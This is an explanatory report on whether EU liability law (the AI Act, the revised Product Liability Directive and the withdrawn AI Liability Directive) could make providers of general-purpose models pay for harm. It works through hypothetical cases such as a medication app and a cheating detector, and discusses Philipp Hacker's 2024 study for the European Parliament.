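# Whether EU AI liability rules could reach providers of general-purpose and frontier models

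## What are the rules, and who is in the chain from model to victim?

Civil liability law determines who must compensate whom for harm. Each of the European Union's 27 member states has its own rules on negligence, proof and damages, supplemented by a smaller set of common EU rules. These rules are hard to apply to harm involving artificial intelligence, because several companies usually contribute to one AI product and even its developers often cannot explain a particular output.

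EU liability rules are especially hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are model providers because they develop such models and supply them to others. People often call the most capable current models "frontier models", but the EU's AI Act does not define the term. It is far from settled whether EU law can make a model provider pay when someone else's product harms a person the provider has never dealt with.

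Suppose a start-up in Germany sells an app that answers questions about medicines. The start-up has not trained a model. Its app sends each question over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), to a general-purpose model that an American company runs on its own servers. The start-up supplies written instructions for the model, the branding and a screen to type into. A user asks whether she can take two medicines together. The app wrongly replies that she can, and she ends up in hospital. She might sue the start-up, the American company or both.

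### Fault, strict liability and proof

The user probably has a contract with the start-up, whose terms she accepted when she installed the app. She may well have no contract with the American company. If so, she would have to rely on tort against that company. Tort is the law of civil wrongs, and it applies even between people who have no contract with each other. EU documents usually call it "non-contractual liability".

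National tort law mostly starts from fault. The claimant, the person suing, has to prove that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally, that she suffered damage, and that the defendant's conduct caused it. Negligence means falling short of a duty of care, which courts measure by some version of what a reasonable person would have done. The app user might argue that the American company should have tested its model on drug interactions but did not, and that proper testing would have prevented the answer she received. Because she carries the burden of proof, she loses if the evidence leaves any of these points open.

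Most of the difficulty with AI lies in the last step. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) argued that opacity, autonomy and complexity can make it excessively hard for a victim to show that something the defendant did led to a specific output. It added that high up-front costs may deter victims from claiming at all.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. The main EU example is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD). Under it, a claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large may expect or that the law requires. A careful manufacturer can therefore be liable, though it has some defences, such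 as proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available.

Lawmakers can help claimants without abandoning either model, usually through a rebuttable presumption. The claimant proves something relatively easy, and the court infers something harder unless the defendant disproves it. Under the PLD, for instance, a court presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it has a duty to hand over, but the manufacturer can still show that the product was safe. A reversal of the burden of proof goes further because the defendant has to clear itself even if the claimant has proved nothing that would support an inference. In 2022 the European Commission rejected a reversal for AI claims, saying the extra exposure to liability might hamper innovation, and described rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist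 tool" available.

### Who stands between the model and the victim

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, calls two of the companies in the example "providers". Under its definitions, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark. The American company is the provider of a model, and the start-up is the provider of a system. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, points out that the model provider and the system provider can be different companies and that duties may apply at both levels. This report calls the American company the model provider and the start-up, which builds the model into its own application, the integrator.

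A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. The patient who consults the app at home is not one, because the AI Act leaves out personal, non-professional use. If a pharmacy ran the app behind the counter and passed its answers on to customers, the pharmacy would be a deployer, and the injured customer might never learn that software was involved. The chain then has four links:

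| Position | What it does | In the medication example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops and supplies the general-purpose model | The American company |
| Integrator | Builds the model into its own product | The German start-up |
| Deployer | Uses the product professionally | Nobody, or a pharmacy |
| Victim | Suffers the harm | The user, or the pharmacy's customer |

The chain is shorter when a company sells a chatbot built on its own model, because that company is both model provider and integrator. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model generally counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available. The chain is longer when another firm fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a narrower purpose) before an integrator buys access to it.

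The AI Act draws an important distinction between a model and a system. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A model is a part of such a system. According to recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become one. On this view, the American company supplies a model through its API, and the app is the system.

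Many of the AI Act's duties depend on how a system is used. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and the AI safety components of certain products as examples of high-risk uses, which face the strictest rules short of a ban. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its provider often does not know what an integrator will do with it. The Act therefore sets separate duties for model providers, such as documenting technical information about the model. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra safety duties. The Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact, so this category includes most frontier models.

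So a liability rule written for high-risk systems could reach the start-up but not the American company, even if the error came from the model. Companies also have a reason to draw the line between model and system where it suits them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how unclear the two terms remain, describes the case of Clearview AI, an American company whose facial recognition system used up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview answered that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of facial data. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The case shows that a company facing a claim will try this argument, but it is weak evidence that the argument works in court, because the paper attributes those outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law.

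### Three EU instruments

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly and in the same words in every member state. A directive, such as the PLD, sets a result that member states must reach by changing their own laws, and a claimant normally sues under the national law that implements it. The AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have worked the same way.

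| | AI Act | PLD | AILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | In force; applies in stages | In force; covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Withdrawn |
| Approach | Public duties, backed by fines | Strict liability for defective products | Easier proof in fault-based claims |
| Who could receive compensation | Nobody, under the Act itself | Natural persons | People, companies and public bodies |
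| For what harm | None | Death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, loss of non-professional data | Whatever national law compensates |
| What the claimant must prove | Not applicable | Defect, damage and causal link, with some presumptions | Fault, damage and causal link, with some presumptions |

The AI Act's column is mostly blank because authorities enforce the Act, and a fine does not compensate the victim. The European Commission acknowledged this when it proposed the AILD, saying that the Act's checks and sanctions are meant to prevent harm and give no individual relief to those who suffer it. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the AILD, made the same distinction to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, when he called the directive an "ex post liability mechanism", meaning that it applies only after harm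 has occurred.

The PLD and the AILD would have served different people, although they look similar in the last row. Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the PLD. A job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software therefore has no claim under it, even if she can prove the bias, unless she also suffers harm that it covers. She would have to rely on another law, such as anti-discrimination rules, or bring a fault-based claim, which the AILD was meant to help with. A business that loses money on a faulty AI tool is in a similar position, because the PLD compensates only natural persons.

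The medication app is a borderline case under both directives. The PLD covers software, including cloud software, but not information as such, and wrong information produced by software harmed the user. The Commission did not intend the AILD to cover harm from a human decision where AI had only supplied advice.

The PLD bars member states from adopting stricter or laxer rules on the matters it governs, with a few exceptions, whereas the AILD would have set a minimum and let countries keep rules more favourable to victims. The European Commission chose a directive because it would bind member states but let them fit the changes into their own liability regimes. It rejected a non-binding recommendation because long-standing legal traditions make member states reluctant to pursue coordinated reform of private law.

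The PLD entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national implementation. The European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. If the start-up launched its app in the summer of 2026 and has not substantially modified it since, the user may have to rely on the old directive.

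### The dates of the AILD

The Commission proposed the AILD on 28 September 2022. On 19 September 2024, Parliament's research service, the EPRS, published a complementary impact assessment by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, according to the European Parliament's legislative history *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

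According to one commentary, Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, agreed on the AILD in December 2023. This is almost certainly a mix-up with the PLD. The member states' representatives confirmed a compromise text with Parliament in January 2024, but the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives its file number as 2022/0302, which is the PLD, while the AILD was 2022/0303. The European Parliament mentions only preliminary discussions of the AILD in the Council, and Parliament's plenary vote was not due until February 2026, four months after the formal withdrawal.

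### What national tort law still decides

Now that the AILD has been withdrawn, national law governs almost all of a fault-based claim against a model provider. Even the European Commission's proposal deliberately left member states to decide how to define fault and causation, which kinds of damage count, how to divide liability among several wrongdoers, how the victim's own carelessness affects a claim, how to calculate damages and how long victims have to sue. Member states now also decide whether to relax the burden of proof for AI, and how far.

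The Commission suggested in 2022 that national duties of care might, for certain tasks, require those who use AI to choose a system with particular characteristics. A court could apply this reasoning to a pharmacy that relied on a general-purpose chatbot for dosage questions. Courts in different countries could disagree about whether it also applies to the company that supplied the model.

National law also fills gaps in the PLD. It sets the standard of proof (how sure the court must be) and the method for calculating compensation, and it determines whether a victim can recover for pain and suffering. It also governs recourse, the right of a company that has paid the victim to recover all or part of the sum from another liable company. If the start-up compensates the app user and then seeks a contribution from the American company, national law largely determines how much it gets. The PLD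 does not displace other claims, so the user can argue that the model was defective under the PLD and, in case that fails, that its provider was negligent under national law.

People disagree about how much the differences between countries matter. The Commission warned in 2022 that without common rules, companies and victims would face 27 liability regimes with different levels of protection. Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP after the withdrawal was announced that victims still had recourse under national law and that the national differences do "not usually mean massive differences in terms of outcome". He was giving a practitioner's impression and offered no comparison of cases. He was also talking about liability law in general, whereas courts have had little occasion to apply these rules to a model provider several steps away from the victim.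 In a cross-border tort claim, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies by default. If the app user fell ill at home in Germany, she would therefore ordinarily have to show that the American company was at fault by German standards.

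## Would the 2022 proposal have covered general-purpose models?

The AILD would have made the app user's case easier to prove without changing German standards of fault. A court could have ordered companies to hand over evidence and presumed part of the causal link. Under the 2022 wording, she could probably have used the presumption against a model provider, but she could have obtained a disclosure order against that provider only if it had also supplied a high-risk AI system.

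### Disclosure of evidence under Article 3

Article 3 would have let a national court order the disclosure of evidence about a specific high-risk AI system that a claimant suspected of causing damage. The order could have gone to the provider, anyone who had taken on a provider's duties under the AI Act, or the user, whom the final AI Act calls the deployer.

A victim could apply for disclosure before suing anyone, but only after the company had refused her direct request. She also had to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. During a lawsuit, the court could order disclosure only if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and weigh the company's interest in keeping trade secrets.

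If a defendant ignored the order, the court hearing the lawsuit would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. This presumption would have been the most valuable part of the directive for someone who suspected that a company had skipped a safety test but could not see the test records, because the court would have presumed fault without them.

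### The presumption of causation under Article 4

Article 4 separated the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output (or its failure to produce one) from the link between that output and the damage. A court would have presumed only the first link. In the medication example, the user would still have had to prove that the app's answer put her in hospital, but not how a missing test led the model to give that answer.

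She would have had to meet three conditions under Article 4(1):

- The defendant was at fault, because it breached a duty of care under EU or national law "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The claimant could prove this or rely on the presumption in Article 3.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The output gave rise to the damage.

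The Commission gave examples of how the second condition would have worked. A company's fault has probably influenced the output if the company breaches a duty to keep an AI system within certain limits of operation and the damage occurs outside those limits. Failing to register the system with an authority probably has not influenced the output.

Article 3 listed its addressees, but Article 4(1) applied to any "defendant", which Article 2 defined as the person against whom someone brings a claim for damages. Most of the argument for including model providers relies on this difference.

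### Two tracks

Both articles treated high-risk systems differently from the rest:

| | High-risk AI system | Any other AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered disclosure | Available | Not available |
| Presumed breach of duty if the defendant ignores the order | Available | Not available |
| Fault the claimant must show | Against the system's provider, breach of a listed AI Act duty; against others, breach of any relevant duty of care | Breach of any relevant duty of care |
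| Presumed link between fault and output | Applies unless the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove it | Applies only if the court finds the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove |

The Commission limited disclosure to high-risk systems because the AI Act requires their providers to keep detailed records, and it considered it disproportionate to expect the same of everyone else. This reason no longer fits general-purpose models well, because the final AI Act also requires their providers to document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found. These documents include many of the records a victim would want to see.

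On the high-risk track, Article 4(2) allowed a claimant suing a provider to establish the necessary fault only by showing a breach of one of five duties. These duties covered the quality of training, validation and testing data; transparency; design for human oversight; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; and prompt correction, withdrawal or recall of a system that breaks the rules. The court also had to take the provider's risk management into account. All five duties fall on the company that supplies the system, and the required level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. Claimants suing a deployer could also rely on other duties in EU or national law.

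### Why a bare model might fall outside

A company supplies a bare model when it offers the model for download or through an API, without an application around it. The AILD would have applied to damage caused by an "AI system", as defined in the AI Act. Under that Act, a model is not a system. The European Commission's *Commission services considerations on possible substantive amendments* (2024), a staff paper for the national governments, says the two notions "must be strictly distinguished".

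The Commission did not deliberately exclude general-purpose models. It published the proposal in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal relied on a draft AI Act that did not yet define such models. Negotiators added a definition later. Some versions of the AI Act treated general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and had that approach survived, the AILD's stricter track would have applied to them almost automatically. Hacker objected to this broad classification in *The European AI Liability Directives*. He argued that general-purpose AI should face high-risk liability only when people put it to a specific high-risk use, since few of its many possible tasks are dangerous. The final AI Act gave general-purpose models their own classification, which the AILD did not mention.

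Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, concludes from this history that the AILD "in principle" did not seem intended for general-purpose models or systems. On a strict reading, she argues, a liability rule that refers to high-risk systems cannot apply to a model. Her conclusion is provisional, because lawmakers could still have updated the draft, and it is plausible for models alone but goes too far for systems. The final AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system as "an AI system which is based on a general-purpose AI model", so ChatGPT, the Commission's own example, would have fallen under the AILD on any reading.

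The Commission's staff updated the draft in July 2024. *Inside Privacy*, the blog of the law firm Covington, described the changes as a matter of numbering, which is mostly accurate. The European Commission's *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024) replaces "user" with "deployer", corrects the cross-references and slightly rewords the duties of deployers. It adds nothing about models to the list of provider duties in Article 4(2), even though the staff paper on amendments had raised the possibility of such an addition.

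One of the corrected cross-references could have extended disclosure orders to some providers of general-purpose models. The 2022 text took its definition of "provider" from the draft AI Act, while the update took it from the final Act, which also covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. Article 3 allowed disclosure orders against "a provider" that held evidence about a high-risk system. Read literally, the updated version would have allowed an order against a model provider whose model was inside such a system. This was probably unintended, because the update's explanatory memorandum still said that requests go to "the provider of an AI system".

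### Why a model provider could still be a defendant

The directive could apply to the provider of a bare model even if the model itself does not meet the definition of an AI system. Article 4(1) requires that the output of an AI system caused the damage and that the defendant's fault probably influenced this output. The defendant need not have supplied the system. In the medication example, the AI system is the start-up's app and its output is the wrong answer. If the American company negligently failed to test its model on drug interactions, that failure may well have influenced the answer.

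In July 2024, the European Commission's staff wrote in *Commission Services analysis of the links between the proposal for AI Liability* that the AILD applied to claims against anyone who had committed a fault, whether or not the AI Act regulated them. The staff gave hackers as an example and expressly included the provider of a general-purpose model that someone else had used to build an AI system.

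Their opinion would not have bound any court, and they gave it almost two years after the Commission made the proposal. But it fits the wording of Article 4(1) better than the narrow reading does. The narrow reading is stronger for Article 3 and for the closed list in Article 4(2), which both refer to high-risk systems and to particular parties. So a model provider would probably have faced the general presumption of causation but not most of the high-risk rules. Hacker's 2024 study for Parliament proposed extending those rules to general-purpose AI.

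Even on the broad reading, the claimant would have needed to rely on a fault, meaning the breach of a duty of care directly intended to protect her from the harm she suffered. National negligence law might have provided such a duty. The Commission's staff left open whether the AI Act's duties for model providers could also qualify.

### A model inside a high-risk system

One of the European Commission's examples is software that uses general-purpose models to estimate whether an AI wrote a student's text. The software is high-risk because universities would use it to detect cheating. Suppose it wrongly flags an essay because the model's developer trained the model badly, and the university's system automatically fails the student. She sues the model provider, and national law allows compensation for this kind of harm.

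Under the 2022 wording, she could have obtained a disclosure order against the software company or the university, but not against the model provider. The software company's files might have helped her a little, because an integrator that builds a high-risk system is entitled to documentation from the model provider, for example about the data used for training and testing. Some of that documentation could have ended up in the evidence.

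Whether a claimant got the easier version of the presumption depended on the system, so the student's claim against the model provider would have qualified as one "concerning a high-risk AI system". The closed list of five duties, however, applied only to the provider of the high-risk system. The student would therefore have had to show a breach of a listed duty if she sued the software company. Against the model provider, she could have relied on any relevant duty of care, but she would have had fewer means of proving a breach.

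Her claim also depends on the university failing her automatically, because the Commission did not want the AILD to cover human decisions that AI had merely informed. If an examiner reads the software's report and then decides to fail her, her claim may fall outside the directive. The staff's example does not address this problem, although a person would normally weigh a cheating detector's probability score before deciding whether to fail a student.

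### A chatbot that is not high-risk

The medication app could be a high-risk system if it counted as a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment. If it does not, the user would have had no disclosure rights under the AILD against anyone, and would have had to prove the American company's negligence with whatever evidence she could find.

If she managed that, she would also have had to persuade the court that the link between the negligence and the answer was excessively difficult to prove. This would probably have been the easier step. The Commission expected courts to consider how autonomous and opaque the system was, and said that the claimant did not have to explain these characteristics or how they made her task harder. A large language model would have been a strong candidate, because even its developers often cannot explain a particular output.

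She might still have lost because the app only gave advice and she decided to take the tablets herself. The Commission left such cases out because, in its view, the damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That makes sense if the defendant is a doctor who weighed an AI recommendation and made a bad decision, but much less sense in a claim against the model provider, because the user's decision to take the tablets doesn't explain why the model gave the wrong answer.

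The directive would have been better suited to chatbots that act on their own. If an insurer's customer-service chatbot, built on another company's model, had cancelled a home insurance policy without an employee's review, the customer would again have had no right to disclosure, because home insurance is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. But the chatbot's output would have caused the loss directly, and the customer could have invoked the presumption against the model provider if national law compensated the financial loss and a court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

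### A provider that supplies the high-risk system itself

Suppose a company builds a CV-screening tool on its own model and sells it to employers. The company is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and all the high-risk rules apply to it. A rejected applicant with a plausible discrimination claim could have asked a court to order the company to disclose evidence about how it trained and tested the tool. If the company disobeyed the order after she had sued, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

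The closed list would have been less of an obstacle in this case. One of its five duties requires a provider to use training, validation and testing data of adequate quality, so a mistake in training the underlying model could have counted as a fault of the system's provider. The provider could have avoided the presumption of causation by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to be open with claimants.

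The outcome changes if the company sells only a general-purpose chatbot and an employer turns it into a tool for ranking applicants. Under the AI Act, a business that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The AILD followed the AI Act on this point, so the employer would have faced the disclosure orders and the closed list. The company that developed the model would have been in much the same position as the model provider in the cheating case.

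### The Council's attempt to remove the tracks

Some national governments criticized the two-track structure. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2024), Belgium argued that a liability regime should not rest on the AI Act's categories at all, and doubted that those categories were relevant to procedural rules meant to benefit victims. Other governments complained that Article 4 was too complex and contained unclear concepts.

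The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (25 October 2024) responded with a much shorter Article 4. It removed the distinction between high-risk and other systems, the closed list of AI Act duties and the requirement that proof be excessively difficult. It also dropped the condition that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage, so proving fault would have been enough on that point. Claimants would still have had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage.

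A model provider would then have faced the same presumption whether its model was in a cheating detector, a medication app or a CV-screening tool. The draft still referred to the output of an "AI system", so lawyers could still have argued about whether it covered models on their own, but the broad reading would have been easier to defend. The presidency offered no new text on disclosure. Instead, it asked governments whether they supported letting victims request evidence before suing, whether the AI Act by itself gave enough help in identifying the liable party, and whether the AILD should adopt wording similar to the PLD's, which is not limited to high-risk products. It scheduled the discussion for 11 November 2024, three months before the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

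## What did the European Parliament's 2024 study propose?

In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), Philipp Hacker proposed keeping the distinction between high-risk and other AI systems but placing general-purpose AI in the stricter category. He also recommended extending the AILD to all software and turning it into a regulation. A month later, the Council presidency wanted to abolish the distinction between high-risk and other systems.

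The recommendations come from an outside author, and Parliament never voted on them. Agence Europe nevertheless attributed them to Parliament in the headline of *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

### Why Parliament wanted a second assessment

The Commission publishes impact assessments with its major proposals to compare the costs and benefits of policy options. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which was in charge of the AILD, asked for a complementary assessment to answer specific questions about the proposal.

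The most basic of these was whether the EU still needed the directive. According to the law firm Noerr, several governments and members of Parliament doubted that it did because the revised PLD already covered software. Industry agreed. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, told Euronews (2024) that more AI liability rules were "highly questionable and likely unnecessary". Consumer groups replied that the law still had gaps.

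Hacker sided with the consumer groups. He argued that the PLD does not adequately cover discrimination, violations of personality rights or purely financial loss. His argument is a good answer to the claim that the two directives duplicate each other, but it doesn't show that national law would fail the rejected job applicant without the AILD.

The AI Act had also changed since 2022. Hogan Lovells pointed out in *The new impact assessment on the EU's AI Liability Directive proposal* that the AILD did not account for the Act's prohibited practices or the need for human oversight of high-risk systems.

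Hacker began with the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). He criticised the Commission for exploring too few options and for an abridged analysis of costs and benefits, particularly those of strict liability. The Commission had decided to ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability in a later review. Linklaters, in *Tackling AI liability*, listed options that Hacker thought it should have examined properly:

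- a regulation in place of a directive
- strict liability with a cap on damages
- broader presumptions of negligence, or a full reversal of the burden of proof that the defendant could still rebut

A cap might have answered a common worry about strict liability, that insurers cannot price an unlimited risk. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* recounts that Parliament had already called for strict liability for high-risk AI in 2020, with compulsory insurance and financial caps. The Commission therefore had a fairly detailed alternative whose costs it could have estimated. Hacker also faulted the Commission for leaving out the environmental impact of AI, such as its energy and water use.

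### General-purpose AI as a "high-impact" system

Hacker objected to the way the AILD borrowed its risk categories from the AI Act. In his view, the Act's high-risk list reflects risks to society and misses some uses that can seriously harm individuals. He proposed a new category for liability purposes, "high-impact AI systems", and left the AI Act's own definition of high risk alone. A law firm's summary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, lists four groups:

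- high-risk AI systems
- general-purpose AI systems
- AI in transport and other products that older sector-specific safety laws govern, such as autonomous vehicles, aviation security and rail
- AI used for insurance other than health and life insurance, which the AI Act already treats as high-risk

All four would have come under Article 3 of the AILD and the high-risk parts of Article 4, according to McCann FitzGerald's *The Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. A person harmed by a general-purpose chatbot would have had the disclosure rights and the easier presumption of causation that the 2022 text reserved for high-risk systems. The customer whose home insurance was cancelled by a chatbot would have gained the same rights, because home insurance would have become high-impact.

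One part of the high-risk track was hard to apply to general-purpose models because it relied on a closed list of duties for providers of high-risk systems, and most of those duties don't bind providers of general-purpose models. Hacker therefore tied a presumption of causation to Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets safety duties for models with systemic risk. These duties include evaluating the model, mitigating systemic risks and keeping documentation, according to MediaLaws. If a provider broke one of them, a court would have presumed that the breach led to the harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove the breach and that the output caused the damage.

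Suppose the American company skipped an evaluation that Article 55 required, and its chatbot told a patient that she could safely combine two medicines. Under the 2022 text, the patient could not have used the AILD to obtain the evaluation records, because the chatbot is not high-risk. Under Hacker's plan, she could have asked the court for them. If they revealed the breach, the company would have had to show that a proper evaluation would not have changed the answer.

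The plan would have worked less well for the start-up's medication app. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI system must be able to serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT qualifies, but an app that answers only questions about medicines may not. If the new category covered only systems, the app's user could have been left on the weaker track even though the same model gave the same wrong answer in both products. Noerr understood Hacker to be asking for the explicit inclusion of models such as GPT-4, which would close this gap. The final text would have needed to include models explicitly, because the disclosure rules in the 2022 text refer to systems.

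The Article 55 presumption would also not have applied to providers of smaller models, since that article covers only models with systemic risk. These providers could still have faced a negligence claim and the AILD's general presumption.

### Can a provider answer for uses it did not foresee?

MediaLaws objects that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the presumption could apply to risks the provider could not have anticipated. The duty to mitigate systemic risks is also vague, so a provider might not learn how much mitigation was enough until a court found that it had done too little.

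An unforeseen use would not have triggered the presumption by itself. The claimant would first have had to establish a breach, so a provider that had met its duties could not have faced the presumption under Article 55. The AI Act also gives providers ways to find out what regulators expect. They can follow an approved code of practice or a harmonised European standard, and those that do neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. No code existed when Hacker's study appeared, but experts working with the Commission's AI Office completed one in July 2025, so the objection about vagueness is weaker now.

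The link between breach and harm is a more serious problem. Article 55 deals with large-scale risks, such as a model helping people to carry out cyberattacks. According to LexBlog, a breach would have supported a presumption that it was linked to "any concrete harmful output". Read literally, that wording could have allowed a failure to test a model's hacking abilities to count against its provider in a case about drug interactions. The provider could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the missing test had nothing to do with medicine. A better rule would require the claimant to show that the breach was at least relevant to the kind of harm she suffered. The 2022 text already had this requirement for its general presumption.

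### Easier disclosure and fewer excuses

Hacker also wanted to lower the threshold for disclosure. A claimant would have had to show only that she had suffered harm and that an AI system was involved, and possibly that it was not implausible that the AI had caused the harm, as Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* explains. She would no longer have had to make her claim plausible with facts and evidence. The company would have had to present the evidence in a form that a consumer or her lawyer could easily understand.

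The lower threshold would have helped victims of general-purpose models considerably, because few of them can say anything specific about how a company trained or tested its model. It would also have made it easier to use claims to obtain trade secrets, so Hacker kept the old threshold for the defendant's competitors. According to MediaLaws, this may not be enough, since a claimant could become a competitor later or pass the documents to one. It suggests strict limits on reusing the documents. Courts already restrict access to confidential documents in other commercial cases, so this seems more a drafting problem than a reason to keep the higher threshold.

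Hacker supported the AILD's rebuttable presumptions but, according to Linklaters, wanted to stop companies from escaping liability merely by pointing out that all machine learning models make mistakes. Otherwise, the provider of a large language model could have used this defence in almost every case. Under his proposal, a company that broke the AI Act and later corrected the breach could still have used the correction to rebut the presumption of causation.

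Hacker also proposed that courts presume causation when human oversight fails. The 2022 text fitted these failures badly because the AILD presumed a link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. If a university lets a cheating detector fail students without a person checking the results, the missing check allows a false accusation to do damage but does not cause the accusation. The change would mainly have helped people suing deployers and providers of high-risk systems, because the AI Act's duties on human oversight apply to those deployers and providers and not to the provider of a bare model.

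### How Hacker's position changed

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (November 2022, revised July 2023), Hacker favoured high-risk liability for general-purpose models only in specific high-risk uses. A provider would have faced the stricter rules if its model was used in a cheating detector, but not if it was used in an app that writes birthday poems. In 2024 he proposed treating general-purpose AI as high-impact whatever its use.

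Changes to the AI Act probably explain much of this. Once the final Act gave providers of general-purpose models their own duties, he could attach a presumption to a breach of those duties. His new category also affected only liability and would not have required model providers to do extra testing.

The two positions still conflict on disclosure, because a disclosure order under the 2024 plan required neither a high-risk use nor proof that the provider had broken a rule. The 2024 position is easier to defend in a law about compensation. A regulator has to decide in advance which uses deserve attention, but a court hears a claim only after someone has suffered harm, when it matters little that most people use the model harmlessly.

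### Why all software?

The AILD would not have helped a victim of ordinary software whose loss fell outside the PLD. According to Noerr, Hacker's main argument for closing this gap is that modern software, even without AI, can be so complex that victims struggle to prove fault and causation. A company that loses a contract because conventional accounting software deleted its records may know as little about the cause as someone harmed by a chatbot.

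A law for all software would also have avoided disputes about what counts as AI. Hacker considered the AI Act's definition too broad to separate AI clearly from traditional software. If lawmakers insisted on a law for AI alone, he wanted official guidelines with examples. MediaLaws instead proposes a checklist of technical characteristics in an annex, which lawmakers could update. For model providers, a software law could have made the distinction between models and systems less important, if lawmakers treated models as software.

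Under Hacker's proposal, disclosure would have applied to all software, but courts would have presumed causation for non-AI software only if the claimant would otherwise have found it excessively difficult to prove. MediaLaws objects that this test makes little sense outside AI, because under the AILD courts would have considered characteristics such as autonomy and opacity. Developers of ordinary software also have no set of duties like those in the AI Act that they could follow to show they had been careful.

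Courts could adapt the test by asking how complex the software is and whether the claimant can see the code. But an expert who obtains the code and logs of a conventional program can often trace the error, which is usually not possible with a large language model. Disclosure therefore solves more of the problem for ordinary software, so the case for extending the presumption to it is weaker than the case for extending disclosure.

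### Harms beyond product liability

The new instrument would have covered several kinds of harm that the PLD excludes or covers only in part. The law-firm summaries list discrimination, violations of personality rights and other fundamental rights, damage to professionally used property, pure economic loss and sustainability effects. Personality rights protect interests such as reputation and privacy, which a chatbot could harm by inventing a criminal record for a real person. Inside Privacy counts intellectual property as professional property, and on that reading the instrument would also have covered some disputes between businesses.

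Hacker thought the AILD left a gap for discrimination, hate speech and fake news from generative AI, according to McCann FitzGerald. He wanted it to cover discrimination explicitly, and he regarded access to data and algorithms as essential for proving discrimination.

Victims might not always have been able to recover money for these harms, because easier proof does not help someone whose national law does not compensate her loss. German negligence law, for example, generally does not protect people against purely financial loss. Unless a regulation had created a right to compensation as well as easing proof, the listed harms would have been compensated in some countries but not in others.

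Sustainability is the hardest item to fit into a compensation claim. Hacker (2023) had earlier suggested treating unsustainable design as a product defect, to encourage companies to build models that use fewer resources. But the emissions from training a model affect nearly everyone slightly, and a claimant would struggle to show what part of her loss they caused. The same article also suggested a sustainability assessment under the AI Act, which seems a better way to deal with the problem.

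### Strict liability for some systems

Law firms disagreed about how far Hacker supported strict liability. McCann FitzGerald listed it as a recommendation for high-risk systems, while Inside Privacy reported that he only wanted a more detailed assessment of it, perhaps in preparation for a future regulation. The official abstract supports Inside Privacy's reading, because it says the study "recommends" a software liability regulation but only "discusses" a mixed framework of fault-based and strict liability.

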